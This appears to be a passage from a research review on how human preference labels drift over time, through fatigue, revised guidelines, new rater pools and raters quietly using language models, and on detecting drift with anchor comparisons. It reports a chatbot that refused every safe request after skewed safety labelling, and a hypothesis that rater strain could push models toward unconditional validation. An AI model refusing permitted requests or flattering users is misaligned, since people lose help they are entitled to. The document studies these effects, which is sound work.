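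Fatigue that disappears after a night's rest need not cause drift over an annotation campaign. If sessions are as long in the twentieth week as in the first, each week contains the same mixture of fresh and tired answers. Fatigue still makes the labels less informative and makes neighbouring labels from one rater dependent, but their distribution stays the same from week to week. Drift begins if sessions get longer, breaks get shorter, or raters come to care less about the work over the months.

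### Falling agreement over seven batches

The most detailed record of a decline over weeks is in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). It covers sentiment labels for 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Three undergraduates, all native speakers, labelled the tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They trained on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then labelled the rest in seven batches of 500.

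The study measures agreement with Randolph's kappa (κ), which is 0 when raters agree as often as they would by labeling at random and 1 when they always agree. κ fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, two raters gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% of the time at the end. The sharpest fall, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. κ for the whole dataset was 0.76, which is conventionally considered excellent but does not show the decline.

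Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for signs of careless work by measuring runs of identical consecutive labels. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and two of the three raters produced more runs of five or more from the fifth batch onward. They interpret this as labelling on autopilot.

But runs of this length are weak evidence. In the final dataset, about 43% of tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. A perfectly careful rater who saw tweets in these proportions in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6 tweets. If the later batches contained somewhat more tweets of one kind, the average could reach 1.7 or 1.9 even if the rater stayed just as careful.

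Speed did not explain the decline either. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but raters sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was steady. Agreement collapsed after speed had levelled off. Raters also worked about equally fast whether they agreed or disagreed on a tweet. Longer tweets and tweets whose language was uncertain had much the same agreement as others.

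The strongest predictor was the time between the first and last of the three labels on a tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Agreement between raters labeling the same tweet drops from 0.98 to 0.80 as soon as the gap between their labels exceeds a minute, and is no lower for gaps of several hours. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that raters who label a tweet within minutes of one another have similar energy and interpret borderline cases in the same way, but a gradual change in energy or interpretation should reduce agreement gradually.

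People working separately at 9 to 20 seconds per tweet would also not easily stay within a minute of one another for 901 tweets, nearly two batches. The students probably started together, and perhaps sat together. The protocol had them work independently, without seeing one another's labels, but people in one room can discuss a difficult tweet. Discussion would explain why they almost never disagreed, even though negative and neutral are hard to tell apart in much of the material and most disagreements in the dataset are between those two labels. It would also mean that the near-perfect agreement reflects the raters' influence on one another more than the quality of their labels.

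The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh. The early agreement figures may therefore be high because these three people worked together, and 0.60 to 0.65 may be the agreement they reach when they work separately. In that case, agreement could have fallen without any fatigue. Comparing agreement at short and long gaps within the same batch would help separate these explanations.

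The university calendar may be another cause. The first three batches fell during ordinary lectures in March, the fifth coincided with tests and deadlines at the end of the quarter, and the seventh with preparation for the end of the semester. Exam pressure could have made the students spread out their work, take less care, or both. Full-time raters would not have the same calendar, so the size of this decline may not carry over to projects that employ them.

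The study recommends that raters finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label the same items together online. If the high agreement came from discussion, shared sessions would raise κ without necessarily making the labels more accurate.

These are also labels of single texts, which change when a rater moves the line between negative and neutral. In a comparison, a higher or lower standard affects both texts and cancels out, but the effects of random answers and shortcuts do not.

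### When raters see the same comparison again

The closest evidence for responses from AI systems is a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a person. Ten people returned after three days and judged the same pairs of responses again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices first marked "slightly better" were less consistent than those marked "much better", so the researchers tested their models only on the latter.

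The Bradley–Terry model predicts this rate for someone with a stable 80–20 preference on every pair, so the rate alone is not evidence of fatigue or a change of mind. The sample is small, and the match with the formula is approximate because raters could mark two responses "about the same." *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) likewise found that qualified raters were often inconsistent when they judged complex, high-quality responses.

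The direction of the changes can also suggest their cause. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether contrasting phrases in research papers were annoying, with 80 hidden repeats each. They gave the same label on 61 and 67 of the repeats. One of them changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which suggests random inconsistency, because careless use of a shortcut or a new opinion about such phrases would change more labels in one direction than the other.

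An annotator's answers can also change in a pattern that isn't due to carelessness. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment does in the story, then repeated the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Both sets of labels went through similar stages of the story, but with each stage starting one segment earlier or later. Treating these changes as random noise would miss that the expert had read the story in two coherent ways.

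### Changed choices about kidney patients

The largest study of repeated comparisons concerns moral choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of children, and life years that a transplant would add. Participants did up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and the two patients in a new random order each time. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions.

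For each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues identified each person's usual choice and counted how often the person departed from it. The average departure rate ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the comparison. It was lowest when almost all the features favoured one patient and higher when different features favoured different patients. If everyone departed from their usual choice 20% of the time, two answers from the same person to the same comparison would match 68% of the time, so the hardest of these choices may be about as unstable as the comparisons of chatbot responses.

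Much of this inconsistency resembles ordinary Bradley–Terry randomness. People were less consistent when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal scores. They were also somewhat less consistent when they took longer to answer, the opposite of what we would expect if haste were the cause.

The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session to look for changes in how people decided. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12. Each model was fitted to just 60 answers, so some of the disagreement is sampling error.

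The study then split people at the median by how consistently they answered repeated comparisons and by how similar their models were from session to session. It proposes different mechanisms for different groups.

- The 196 people with more consistent answers came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. This includes both those with stable models and those whose models changed.
- The 55 people with inconsistent answers but stable models kept weighing many features, with little change in how they did so.
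- The 153 people with inconsistent answers and changing models gave the features quite different weights from one session to the next. They may have treated each case separately or answered partly at random.

The evidence for this last mechanism is less clear than it looks. The study measures the change in weights by adding up squared changes from each session to the next, so the total can only grow, and random answers would also make it grow.

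Relying on fewer features could come from fatigue, because considering one feature takes less effort than considering eight. It could also come from reflection, if people work out what matters to them by making choices. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow such a change if it comes from reflection and ignore it if it comes from fatigue. They conclude that researchers cannot identify the cause from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

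Models trained to predict these choices did worse for unstable people. Neural networks fitted to each person separately under the Bradley–Terry assumption had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual choice at random 20% of the time, even a model that always predicts their usual choice will be wrong 20% of the time.

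A trend in the errors is better evidence of drift. Among people who were unstable on both measures, models trained on one session made more errors the further ahead they had to predict. The trend was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and just short of significant for the second. Random inconsistency at a constant rate would not produce this trend. A change in preferences would, but so would growing carelessness, since careless answers are harder for any model to predict. The study lasted little more than a week and used hypothetical choices made by members of the public, so it cannot show how much a paid rater changes over months.

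### Scores with no settled opinion behind them

Some ratings may not express any preference that could change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM for cases in which a person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. They studied 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and the average difference was 35 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

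The researchers sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They called 25 "non-attitudes", meaning answers from someone with no real opinion. They judged another 14 to be preferences the rater had constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like inattention, such as a score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. The remaining case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view.

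These proportions illustrate large inconsistencies but don't measure how common they are, because the selection excluded everyone who gave similar scores twice. A broader search found differences of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, or 20%. But in about half of those 136, the responses were not identical, so different scores may have been reasonable. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could have a preference about the content.

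An annotator's scores can vary more than their comparisons. Someone who rates a greeting at 50 one day and 100 the next may be using the scale differently, and might still choose the same response from a pair on both days. If they have no preference, their choices will be close to random, and the two responses should get nearly equal scores. These labels do harm mainly when the annotator uses a shortcut to choose.

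In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistent raters are biased toward leniency. Random answers could also explain some of the lower scores, because scores scattered around 50 would lower the average for a prompt that careful raters would score at 80.

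### Shifts that many raters share

The lapses and changes described so far are specific to each rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful working conditions could shift many raters in the same direction. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that immediately acknowledge and validate a person's feelings over responses that move on to practical help. The strain might come from disturbing prompts in the comparisons, or from other work if the same raters also review violent or abusive material.

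There is no direct evidence yet that psychological strain on annotators affects preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rely on reports of strain among content moderators and people who label unsafe material. They say that little is known about the conditions of people who compare chatbot responses, and they do not claim that strain affected the data behind any particular model.

The statistical part of their argument applies to any shared shift, whatever its cause. Suppose every rater's chance of preferring the more validating response rises by 3 percentage points. Each rater's chance also varies by a personal amount, typically 10 points up or down. Averaging over 1,000 raters reduces the personal part to about 0.3 points because most of it cancels, but adding more raters under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shared 3 points.

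Shared shifts that varied in direction from month to month would cancel out over many months, but a six-week campaign may include only one or two of them.

Ordinary quality checks would miss a shared shift. Agreement between raters falls when they become careless separately, but it can stay the same when they all shift together. A random test set would not reveal the shift either, because its labels contain it too.

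A small shift in the labels can have a larger effect on the chatbot. If the share preferring the validating response rises from 50% to 53%, the fitted score difference rises from 0 to 0.12. Developers then train the language model to raise its scores, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the 0.12 difference multiplies the odds of the validating response relative to the other by exp(0.12/λ). With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. Actual training does not reach this ideal exactly, and the effect depends on how the reward model scores all other possible responses.

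Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for unconditional validation increases with their total exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires the labelling companies' records of what each rater saw and when. The other four concern the finished models. One is that the validating style should be strongest in replies about trauma and loneliness and weakest in replies to neutral factual questions.

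They also plan a pilot study using 200 prompts and three versions of the open model Tulu 3 from successive stages of its training. The pilot would test whether their measures of validating language are reliable and can distinguish between kinds of prompts. It could not test whether strain changed human labels, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons in Tulu 3's training.

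If records from a real campaign showed that preferences stayed the same over time after researchers accounted for prompt topics, model versions, and guideline changes, a shared state would have little left to explain. A shift in preferences after raters had seen more distressing material would support the hypothesis, but only an experiment that varied working conditions could show that the strain caused it.

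## Revised guidelines and changed rater pools

A revised guideline or a new labelling firm changes labels on a particular day, whereas learning and fatigue change them gradually, with no identifiable start date. The developer usually knows the day because it sent out the instructions or signed the contract. If the dataset stores the guideline version and the rater's firm with every label, a researcher can compare labels from before and after the change.

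In exam marking, the researcher could model such a jump by adding one number to every mark after the date. In a comparison that number would cancel, so the jump has to enter through the weights that raters give to features:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ((w + z·u) · Δ)

Here Δ lists the differences between the two responses on features such as helpfulness and caution, w holds the old weights, and u holds the change in each weight. The switch z is 0 for labels made under the old guideline and 1 for labels made under the new one. The researcher estimates only one extra number per feature, whereas modeling a gradual change would require estimating a curve per feature and assuming how smooth it is.

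Without a recorded date, the researcher has to guess when the jump happened. Suppose a revision at the end of week 4 lowers the share of raters who prefer response A from 80% to 20%, but the researcher places it at the end of week 6. Two of the six weeks counted as old then follow the new rule. With equal numbers of labels each week, the old share appears to be 60%, and the jump appears to be 40 percentage points instead of 60.

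### How a new priority order reverses a label

Suppose someone who takes blood-pressure tablets asks a chatbot what to take for a headache. Response A names a common painkiller and gives a dose, but doesn't mention that the drug can interfere with blood-pressure medicine. Response B gives no dose and tells the person to ask a pharmacist which painkillers are safe with their tablets. The raters all think A is more helpful and B is more cautious. They should choose A if the guideline puts helpfulness first and B if it puts avoiding harm first, even though their opinion of each response is the same in both cases.

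Suppose raters follow the guideline 80% of the time. The revision then lowers the share of labels favoring A from 80% to 20%, and the fitted score difference goes from 1.39 to −1.39. If three quarters of the labels predate the revision, the pooled share is 65% and the fitted difference is 0.62, so the reward model still scores A higher, contrary to the current guideline.

When a revised guideline reverses the priority of two criteria, only the pairs in which those criteria conflict are likely to get the opposite label, so average accuracy may change little. Suppose such conflicts make up 10% of pairs, and a reward model trained under the old guideline agrees with raters 75% of the time, both on conflicts and on other pairs. After the revision, it agrees with them on 25% of the conflicts and 75% of the other pairs, or 70% overall. A developer who sees accuracy fall by five points might not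 suspect that the model is now usually wrong about the comparisons the revision was meant to settle.

### Revisions during real projects

OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. For the final evaluations, it told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

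Under an exception in the evaluation guideline, raters should still prefer the more helpful response if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not high-stakes. Medical advice counts as high-stakes, so raters would choose response B for the headache question. For a question about wine stains with a similar trade-off, they could choose the more helpful response under either guideline. The effect of a revision can therefore depend on the topic, and a model of the jump may need separate changes in weight for different kinds of prompt.

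The reward model learned from labels made under one order of priorities, and raters judged the finished chatbot under the other. They still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. That figure does not show how many training labels the second order would have reversed, because InstructGPT could beat a much weaker model on all three criteria.

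Ouyang and colleagues also revised the instructions during the project, partly because they came to better understand what they wanted to measure. At first, raters marked whether each response was "potentially harmful". That question required too much speculation about how people would use the response, so the researchers replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the response contained violent content. Because of these changes, some prompts are missing answers to some questions.

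Safety rules are especially likely to change, since developers revise what a chatbot should refuse as its abilities and users change. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes weekly audits at OpenAI in which researchers read a sample of labels, looked for gaps in the instructions and sent raters new instructions if necessary. In one experiment, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped people in other countries.

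An instruction can also affect which responses raters compare. Mu and colleagues had raters generate four responses to each prompt and rate them from 1 to 7. The instructions called for diverse responses but did not specify how often the responses to a safe request should include a needless refusal, which raters would then mark down. Only a third of the safe requests had one, and the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The chatbot trained on these labels refused every safe request in the evaluation set, even though the safety labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers fixed the data by replacing one response to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50.

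The same team tested a reward model trained on outdated safety labels. The resulting chatbot refused too many safe requests, and adding explicit rules to the reward reduced these refusals by 10%. This is weak evidence that the old guideline caused the over-refusal, because a chatbot trained on current labels also refused too many safe requests, and the same rules reduced those refusals by 16%.

In Mu and colleagues' method, a language model checks responses against written rules, so a corrected rule applies to all the data at once. Correcting human raters' instructions affects only future labels, unless the developer relabels or discards the old ones.

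Researchers sometimes change what they ask of raters without revising the written guidelines. Anthropic largely let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). For the harmlessness data, raters tried to provoke the chatbot and chose the more harmful of two responses. Partway through the project, the researchers sent their regular raters a chat message with ideas to try. One was to ask for vital information and treat factual errors as harmful. A rater who followed this suggestion might start choosing a confident falsehood over a rude remark as the more harmful response.

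Stiennon and colleagues gave raters of Reddit summaries a list of six qualities in roughly descending order of importance, with the essence of the post first, accuracy third and style last. They told raters in the instructions that they would learn to trade these off through practice and feedback. If the researchers had begun to stress accuracy more in their feedback, the labels could have changed while the written guideline stayed the same. A record of guideline versions would not show that change, just as it would not show Anthropic's chat message.

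### Published versions and relabelled items

Several recent datasets document their guideline revisions, though their labels classify or mark up text rather than compare responses. *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) concerns when a new statement from a user should replace an old one in a chatbot's memory. Its labelling rules have eight dated amendments, the last three made after human labels existed. An earlier dataset, STALE, supplied 179 of the test pairs and had labelled them all "changed". Under the newer rules, only 72 of them count as replacing the old statement, and most of the others need confirmation from the user.

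Other projects also revised their guidelines late. For *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset of results from clinical trials, raters labeled the last 360 abstracts using version 1 of the guideline. The researchers wrote version 2, with three main updates, after the raters had finished. In *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of terms from papers on prion disease, raters at first left "died" and "death" unmarked, but the final guideline requires raters to mark both as complications. The team merged the two raters' training labels into one final corpus without keeping a frozen version of each rater's labels. The published table of old and new rules is useful, but it cannot show how many labels each rule changed.

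Relabelling the same items directly measures how much the labels change. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset about inferring a speaker's characteristics from text, relabelled about 3,000 texts for each demographic attribute under refined guidelines. Old and new labels mostly matched for "elderly" but often differed for "child". The texts came from a subset chosen for disagreement, so the changes are probably larger than they would be in the whole corpus.

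Raters can also agree on a label that breaks the rules. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two reviewers checked 511 Arabic posts that two raters had labelled identically and changed 120 of the labels (23.5%). They moved 57 posts from a leftover category to "sociopolitical anxiety" because of a rule about news reports. Some of the other changes may reflect raters' mistakes or a new reading of the categories, so the total overstates the effect of any single rule.

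A developer could relabel a sample of old comparisons in the same way, but would also need other raters to relabel them under the old guideline as a control. In the small test of repeated chatbot comparisons described earlier, people gave a different answer about a third of the time under unchanged instructions. If 40% of labels change under the new guideline and 32% change under the old one, the revision's net effect is only about 8 percentage points.

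### The people behind three preference datasets

The raters for OpenAI's summary comparisons came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and the labelling firms Scale and Lionbridge. Stiennon and colleagues paid them by the hour and kept those who passed a threshold for speed and agreement with the researchers. Of the 21 raters who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

Dismissing the weakest performers should gradually move a rater pool towards the researchers' own preferences. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, this may have had little effect on the reward model, which did not become more accurate when they left out labels from raters who agreed with them less often.

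For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale. Candidates took a screening test that compared their rankings and their flags for sensitive content with the researchers' own. The researchers also looked for people who could recognise sensitive content about different cultural groups.

Anthropic's 2022 data came mainly from about 30 "select" raters, roughly half from Upwork and half from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Bai and colleagues chose the select MTurk raters from among the most prolific, based on the quality of their writing rather than their labels. The MTurk raters usually supplied 80–85% of the select group's weekly comparisons. They took on more work, and they were paid per task, which gave them a reason to finish conversations quickly, while the Upwork raters were paid by the hour.

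This imbalance means that the pool's preferences could change without anyone joining or leaving. Suppose 70% of MTurk raters and 50% of Upwork raters prefer the longer of two responses. When MTurk supplies 85% of the labels, the longer response wins 67% of the time, a fitted difference of 0.71. If a pay change leads the two groups to supply equal numbers of labels, the longer response wins 60% of the time and the difference falls to 0.41. Anthropic did raise the pay rate during the project, after raters pointed out that they were earning less when one type of model responded more slowly.

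A second, larger group of MTurk raters worked less regularly and mostly on provoking harmful responses. A reward model trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness labels therefore learns from partly different people for each.

The models that generated the responses changed too. Anthropic first collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons with its initial model, then 52,000 with a system that chose the best of several responses, and finally 22,000 with models that it updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. Bai and colleagues warn that the pool of raters also changed and that its quality probably improved, which complicates their test of whether the weekly updates helped. During the last stage, they also let Upwork raters edit a response and recorded the edit as better than the original, which affected less than 10% of that stage's data. Several of these changes fall in the same weeks,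 so dates alone would not separate them.

### A stricter newcomer

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, measured how much one new rater can distort a trend in ratings of an AI agent that interviews job candidates by video. Between March and August 2026, raters scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, using a nine-part checklist that included response delay, audio quality and conversation structure. Rater A worked alone until 21 May, when Rater B joined and began scoring about half of each batch.

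B's overall scores were 0.79 standard deviations below A's in the batches they shared. B scored 112 of the 260 recordings (43%) in the 10 August batch, which by itself lowered the batch average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. After adjustment for who did the scoring, the agent had improved by 0.48 since 9 May, but the raw average had risen by only 0.13.

Over the whole period, the adjusted scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations, while the raw trend was almost flat, at 0.002 a month. Batch date explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding rater identity raised this to 16.2%. A's scores, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month.

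Zhang and Esposito could make the adjustment because A and B had worked on the same batches. The adjusted trend could still reflect a change in standards that both raters shared, or a change in the candidates, who increasingly came from search engines and advertising instead of referrals.

B was stricter than A by 1.40 standard deviations on response delay but by only 0.13 on conversation structure, and within the same batches B reported critical failures less often than A, by 2.2 percentage points. The raters differed most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and least on whether something had happened, such as the video freezing. The overall gap also varied between batches, from 0.53 to 0.90, so subtracting 0.79 from every comparison of A and B would only be roughly right.

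### How much would survive in comparisons

These are rubric scores of single interviews. If A and B had instead chosen the better of two interviews, any deduction that B made from every interview would have cancelled out.

A and B's difference over response delay might not cancel out when they compare two interviews. Suppose A accepts two-second pauses but B does not. One interview is quick but poorly organised, and the other is well organised but has these pauses. A prefers the second, while B may prefer the first. We cannot tell from Zhang and Esposito's data how often the two would disagree in this way, because A and B scored different recordings.

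*Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of teams' creative proposals, comes closer to an answer because four raters scored all 148 submissions. The most lenient rater's average was 5.36 and the strictest's was 3.05. This gap disappears when each rater's scores are used only to rank the teams, but the rankings still differed considerably, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 between pairs of raters.

If scores are roughly normally distributed, two raters whose scores have correlation ρ put a random pair in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Correlations of 0.35 and 0.55 give 61% and 69%. Replacing one of these raters with another would therefore reverse between 31% and 39% of comparisons, partly because of random inconsistency, even with all differences in severity removed.

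New raters can reduce a reward model's accuracy much less, because the model learns what many raters have in common. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters they had been trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others. The 2.8-point drop is modest, but all these raters came from the same two suppliers and had passed the same screening. Accuracy could fall further with raters from a new firm that recruits and trains them differently.

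Switching from generalists to specialists could also shift the labels more, even if the guideline stays the same. If doctors replace general raters on medical questions, they will tend to notice the same errors that the general raters missed, so the shift will not average out. A developer would usually want the reward model to follow the doctors, so it is important to know which labels are theirs.

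### Raters who use a language model

A rater can also paste both responses into a language model and submit its choice. The records still show the same rater, firm and guideline, even though the model made the judgement. Pay per task, which rewarded speed among Anthropic's MTurk raters, gives raters a reason to do this.

If raters start passing comparisons to a language model, the usual check on agreement between raters could make the labels look better. Suppose unaided raters prefer response A to a longer response B 60% of the time, so two of them agree on 52% of comparisons. Each then passes half of their comparisons to the same model, which always picks B. A's share falls to 30%, which reverses the preference, but agreement rises to 58% because the raters now share a source.

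This change has no single date, since raters may take up the habit at different times. The data could also jump later if a provider's update changes the model's preferences, and the labelling project would have no reason to record the date of that update. Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each version of an AI judge as a separate rater. A developer can do that for models it uses openly, but not for those its raters use in secret.

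## Telling a change in the judges from a change in the answers

Meta collected the human preference data for *Llama 2* in 14 weekly batches. Over that period, the share of comparisons that raters marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply, while the share they marked "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to improvements in its chat models, which meant raters more often had to choose between two equally good responses.

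Other things changed in the same weeks. Meta asked raters to write fairly simple prompts at first, then progressively harder ones. It added raters as the project grew, and the existing raters gained practice. The average response grew from 159 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first batch to 259 in the last, so each comparison took more reading.

Meta has some evidence that the prompts got harder. When it used a reward model to score sampled responses to the prompts from each batch, the best and median scores both fell over time. But training on comparisons determines only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts aren't necessarily comparable. Meta's scores may be roughly comparable, since they rose with human ratings of quality on a seven-point scale. If so, some of the late near-ties may have been between two weak answers to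 a hard prompt rather than two equally strong ones.

### Several causes, one number

Suppose a rater perceives the difference between two responses with the usual logistic noise, and marks "negligibly better" when the perceived difference is smaller than a cut-off c in either direction. The share of such ratings is

σ(c − kd) − σ(−c − kd)

Here d is the real difference in score and k is the rater's discrimination, meaning how strongly their perception responds to it. With d = 2, k = 1 and c = 1, the share is 22%. It rises to about 38% if the models improve until d is 1. It also rises to about 38% if harder prompts or tiredness halve k, or if raters become more reluctant to call a difference real and c goes up to 1.6.

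Having two raters judge each pair would help a little. If only the cut-off rises, the better response still wins 88% of the time and two raters still agree on 79% of pairs. If the responses become closer or the raters less discerning, the better response wins 73% of the time and agreement falls to 61%. The agreement rate can't distinguish these last two cases, because d and k appear only as the product kd. Meta published the size of each batch, the average lengths and a chart of the ratings, none of which shows how the same responses were judged at different times.

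The ambiguity also affects how a developer interprets a reward model's accuracy. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched raters' preferences on 80.7% of "significantly better" comparisons, 67.5% of "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better" ones. Suppose the shares of these four ratings went from 20, 30, 30 and 20% in an early batch to 10, 20, 30 and 40% in a late one. Accuracy would fall from 65.6% to 61.7% even if the reward model did equally well within each category. The developer might conclude that the old labels had gone out of date when the new comparisons were between responses closer in quality.

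### Anchor comparisons

The most direct way to tell the two apart is to keep some of the responses the same. An anchor comparison is a fixed comparison, or a comparison between fixed sources, that a project puts into many batches. If raters' judgments of it change, the raters have probably changed.

To guard against labeler drift, Stiennon and colleagues included in most batches comparisons between human-written reference summaries and summaries from a supervised baseline, a model trained to imitate such references. They tracked how often raters preferred one source to the other and found that the rate stayed relatively constant, "within noise".

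This is good evidence against a large shift in how raters weighed these two kinds of summary. They don't report the rates or the number of anchors per batch, so it is harder to say how small a shift the result excludes. Their training data give a rough idea of the scale. By the second reward model, the data included 5,404 comparisons of references with summaries from the first supervised model and 12,779 with summaries from its larger successor. If the 12,779 were spread evenly over ten batches, each batch would have had about 1,280.

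The switch between supervised models also points to a risk in replacing the baseline in a project's anchors. The preference rate can move even though no rater has changed, or stay level because a better baseline happens to offset a change in the raters.

Anchor comparisons between fixed sources use new prompts each time, so a batch with unusual prompts can change how often raters prefer one source. Fixed pairs avoid this, but raters may remember or discuss them. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters a shared chat room to discuss difficult comparisons, which helps with training but would also let raters discuss the fixed pairs.

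Meta could have separated its three main explanations by saving some early prompts and responses, keeping an early model, and adding a few mixed comparisons to every batch.

| Prompts | Responses | What can move the share of "unsure" ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Saved from the first batch | Saved from the first batch | Raters |
| Saved from the first batch | New, from the latest models | Raters and models |
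| New | New, from the first models | Raters and prompts |
| New | New, from the latest models | Raters, prompts and models |

If the share rose by 4 points in the first row and 14 in the second, the raters would account for about 4 points and the better models for about 10. This split is approximate because the causes can interact. For example, a better model may produce many near-ties on easy prompts and few on hard ones.

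### How many anchors a batch needs

Suppose raters prefer the baseline in 70% of anchors in one batch and the true rate in a later batch is 75%. The number of anchors each batch needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.75, n is about 1,250.

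| Change in the preference rate | Anchors per batch |
|---|---|
| 70% to 80% | 290 |
| 70% to 75% | 1,250 |
| 70% to 73% | 3,550 |
| 70% to 71% | 32,600 |

For Meta, 1,250 anchors would have been over a fifth of the first batch of 5,561 comparisons but only 0.5% of the last. A project that expects gradual drift can use fewer anchors per batch by fitting a trend across all the batches. If the rate climbs steadily from 70% to 75% over 14 batches, about 460 anchors per batch give the same 80% chance of detecting the change.

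These figures assume independent labels. If the labels a rater gives to two anchors have a correlation of 0.05, the Kish formula limits the effective sample size of 25 raters to 500, however many anchors they judge. With 100 raters, each would need to judge about 32 anchors, or 3,200 labels in all, to match 1,250 independent labels. These numbers apply when each batch has different raters. If the same people judge the anchors both times, their lasting preferences cancel out of the change, and fewer labels are needed.

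### Anchors for care and anchors for taste

A project also has to decide what kind of pair to use as an anchor. Suppose the share of comparisons that raters judge carefully falls from 90% to 70%, and they pick at random in the rest. If careful raters favour one response in an anchor pair 95% of the time, the observed share for that response falls from 90.5% to 81.5%. On an evenly balanced anchor, the share stays at 50% because random picks also split evenly.

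Balanced anchors are better at detecting changes in taste. In the earlier example, where a rater's weights on accuracy and length swap, the share choosing the accurate but shorter answer went from 40% to 60%. The swap would have made little difference if one response had been better on both features. An anchor also can't detect a change in the weight given to a feature on which its two responses are alike, so the summary anchors would not have detected a new rule about medical advice.

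Companies already use lopsided items, which they call golden questions, to check whether raters are working carefully. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model a company that pays a bonus to raters who pass such a check, and raters who choose their effort with the bonus in mind. They conclude from the model that a golden question should have a highly certain answer and look like ordinary work. In experiments on Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants, questions chosen this way revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which instruct people to give a particular answer.

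Liu and colleagues also show why adding golden questions helps less than standard statistics would suggest. If a rater's effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging it would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, n. But raters adjust their effort to the check, so the relevant rate is only 1/√(n log n).

Golden questions rarely reveal drift in taste, because their answers are so clear that careful raters give the same ones before and after it. If a project also includes balanced anchors, and raters' answers to those change while they keep passing the golden questions, the cause is probably a change in preferences rather than carelessness.

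### Hidden repeats

The rate on anchors can change because different people are judging them. Hidden repeats, which are items that the same rater judges twice without knowing it, rule out that explanation, but only for raters who stay with the project.

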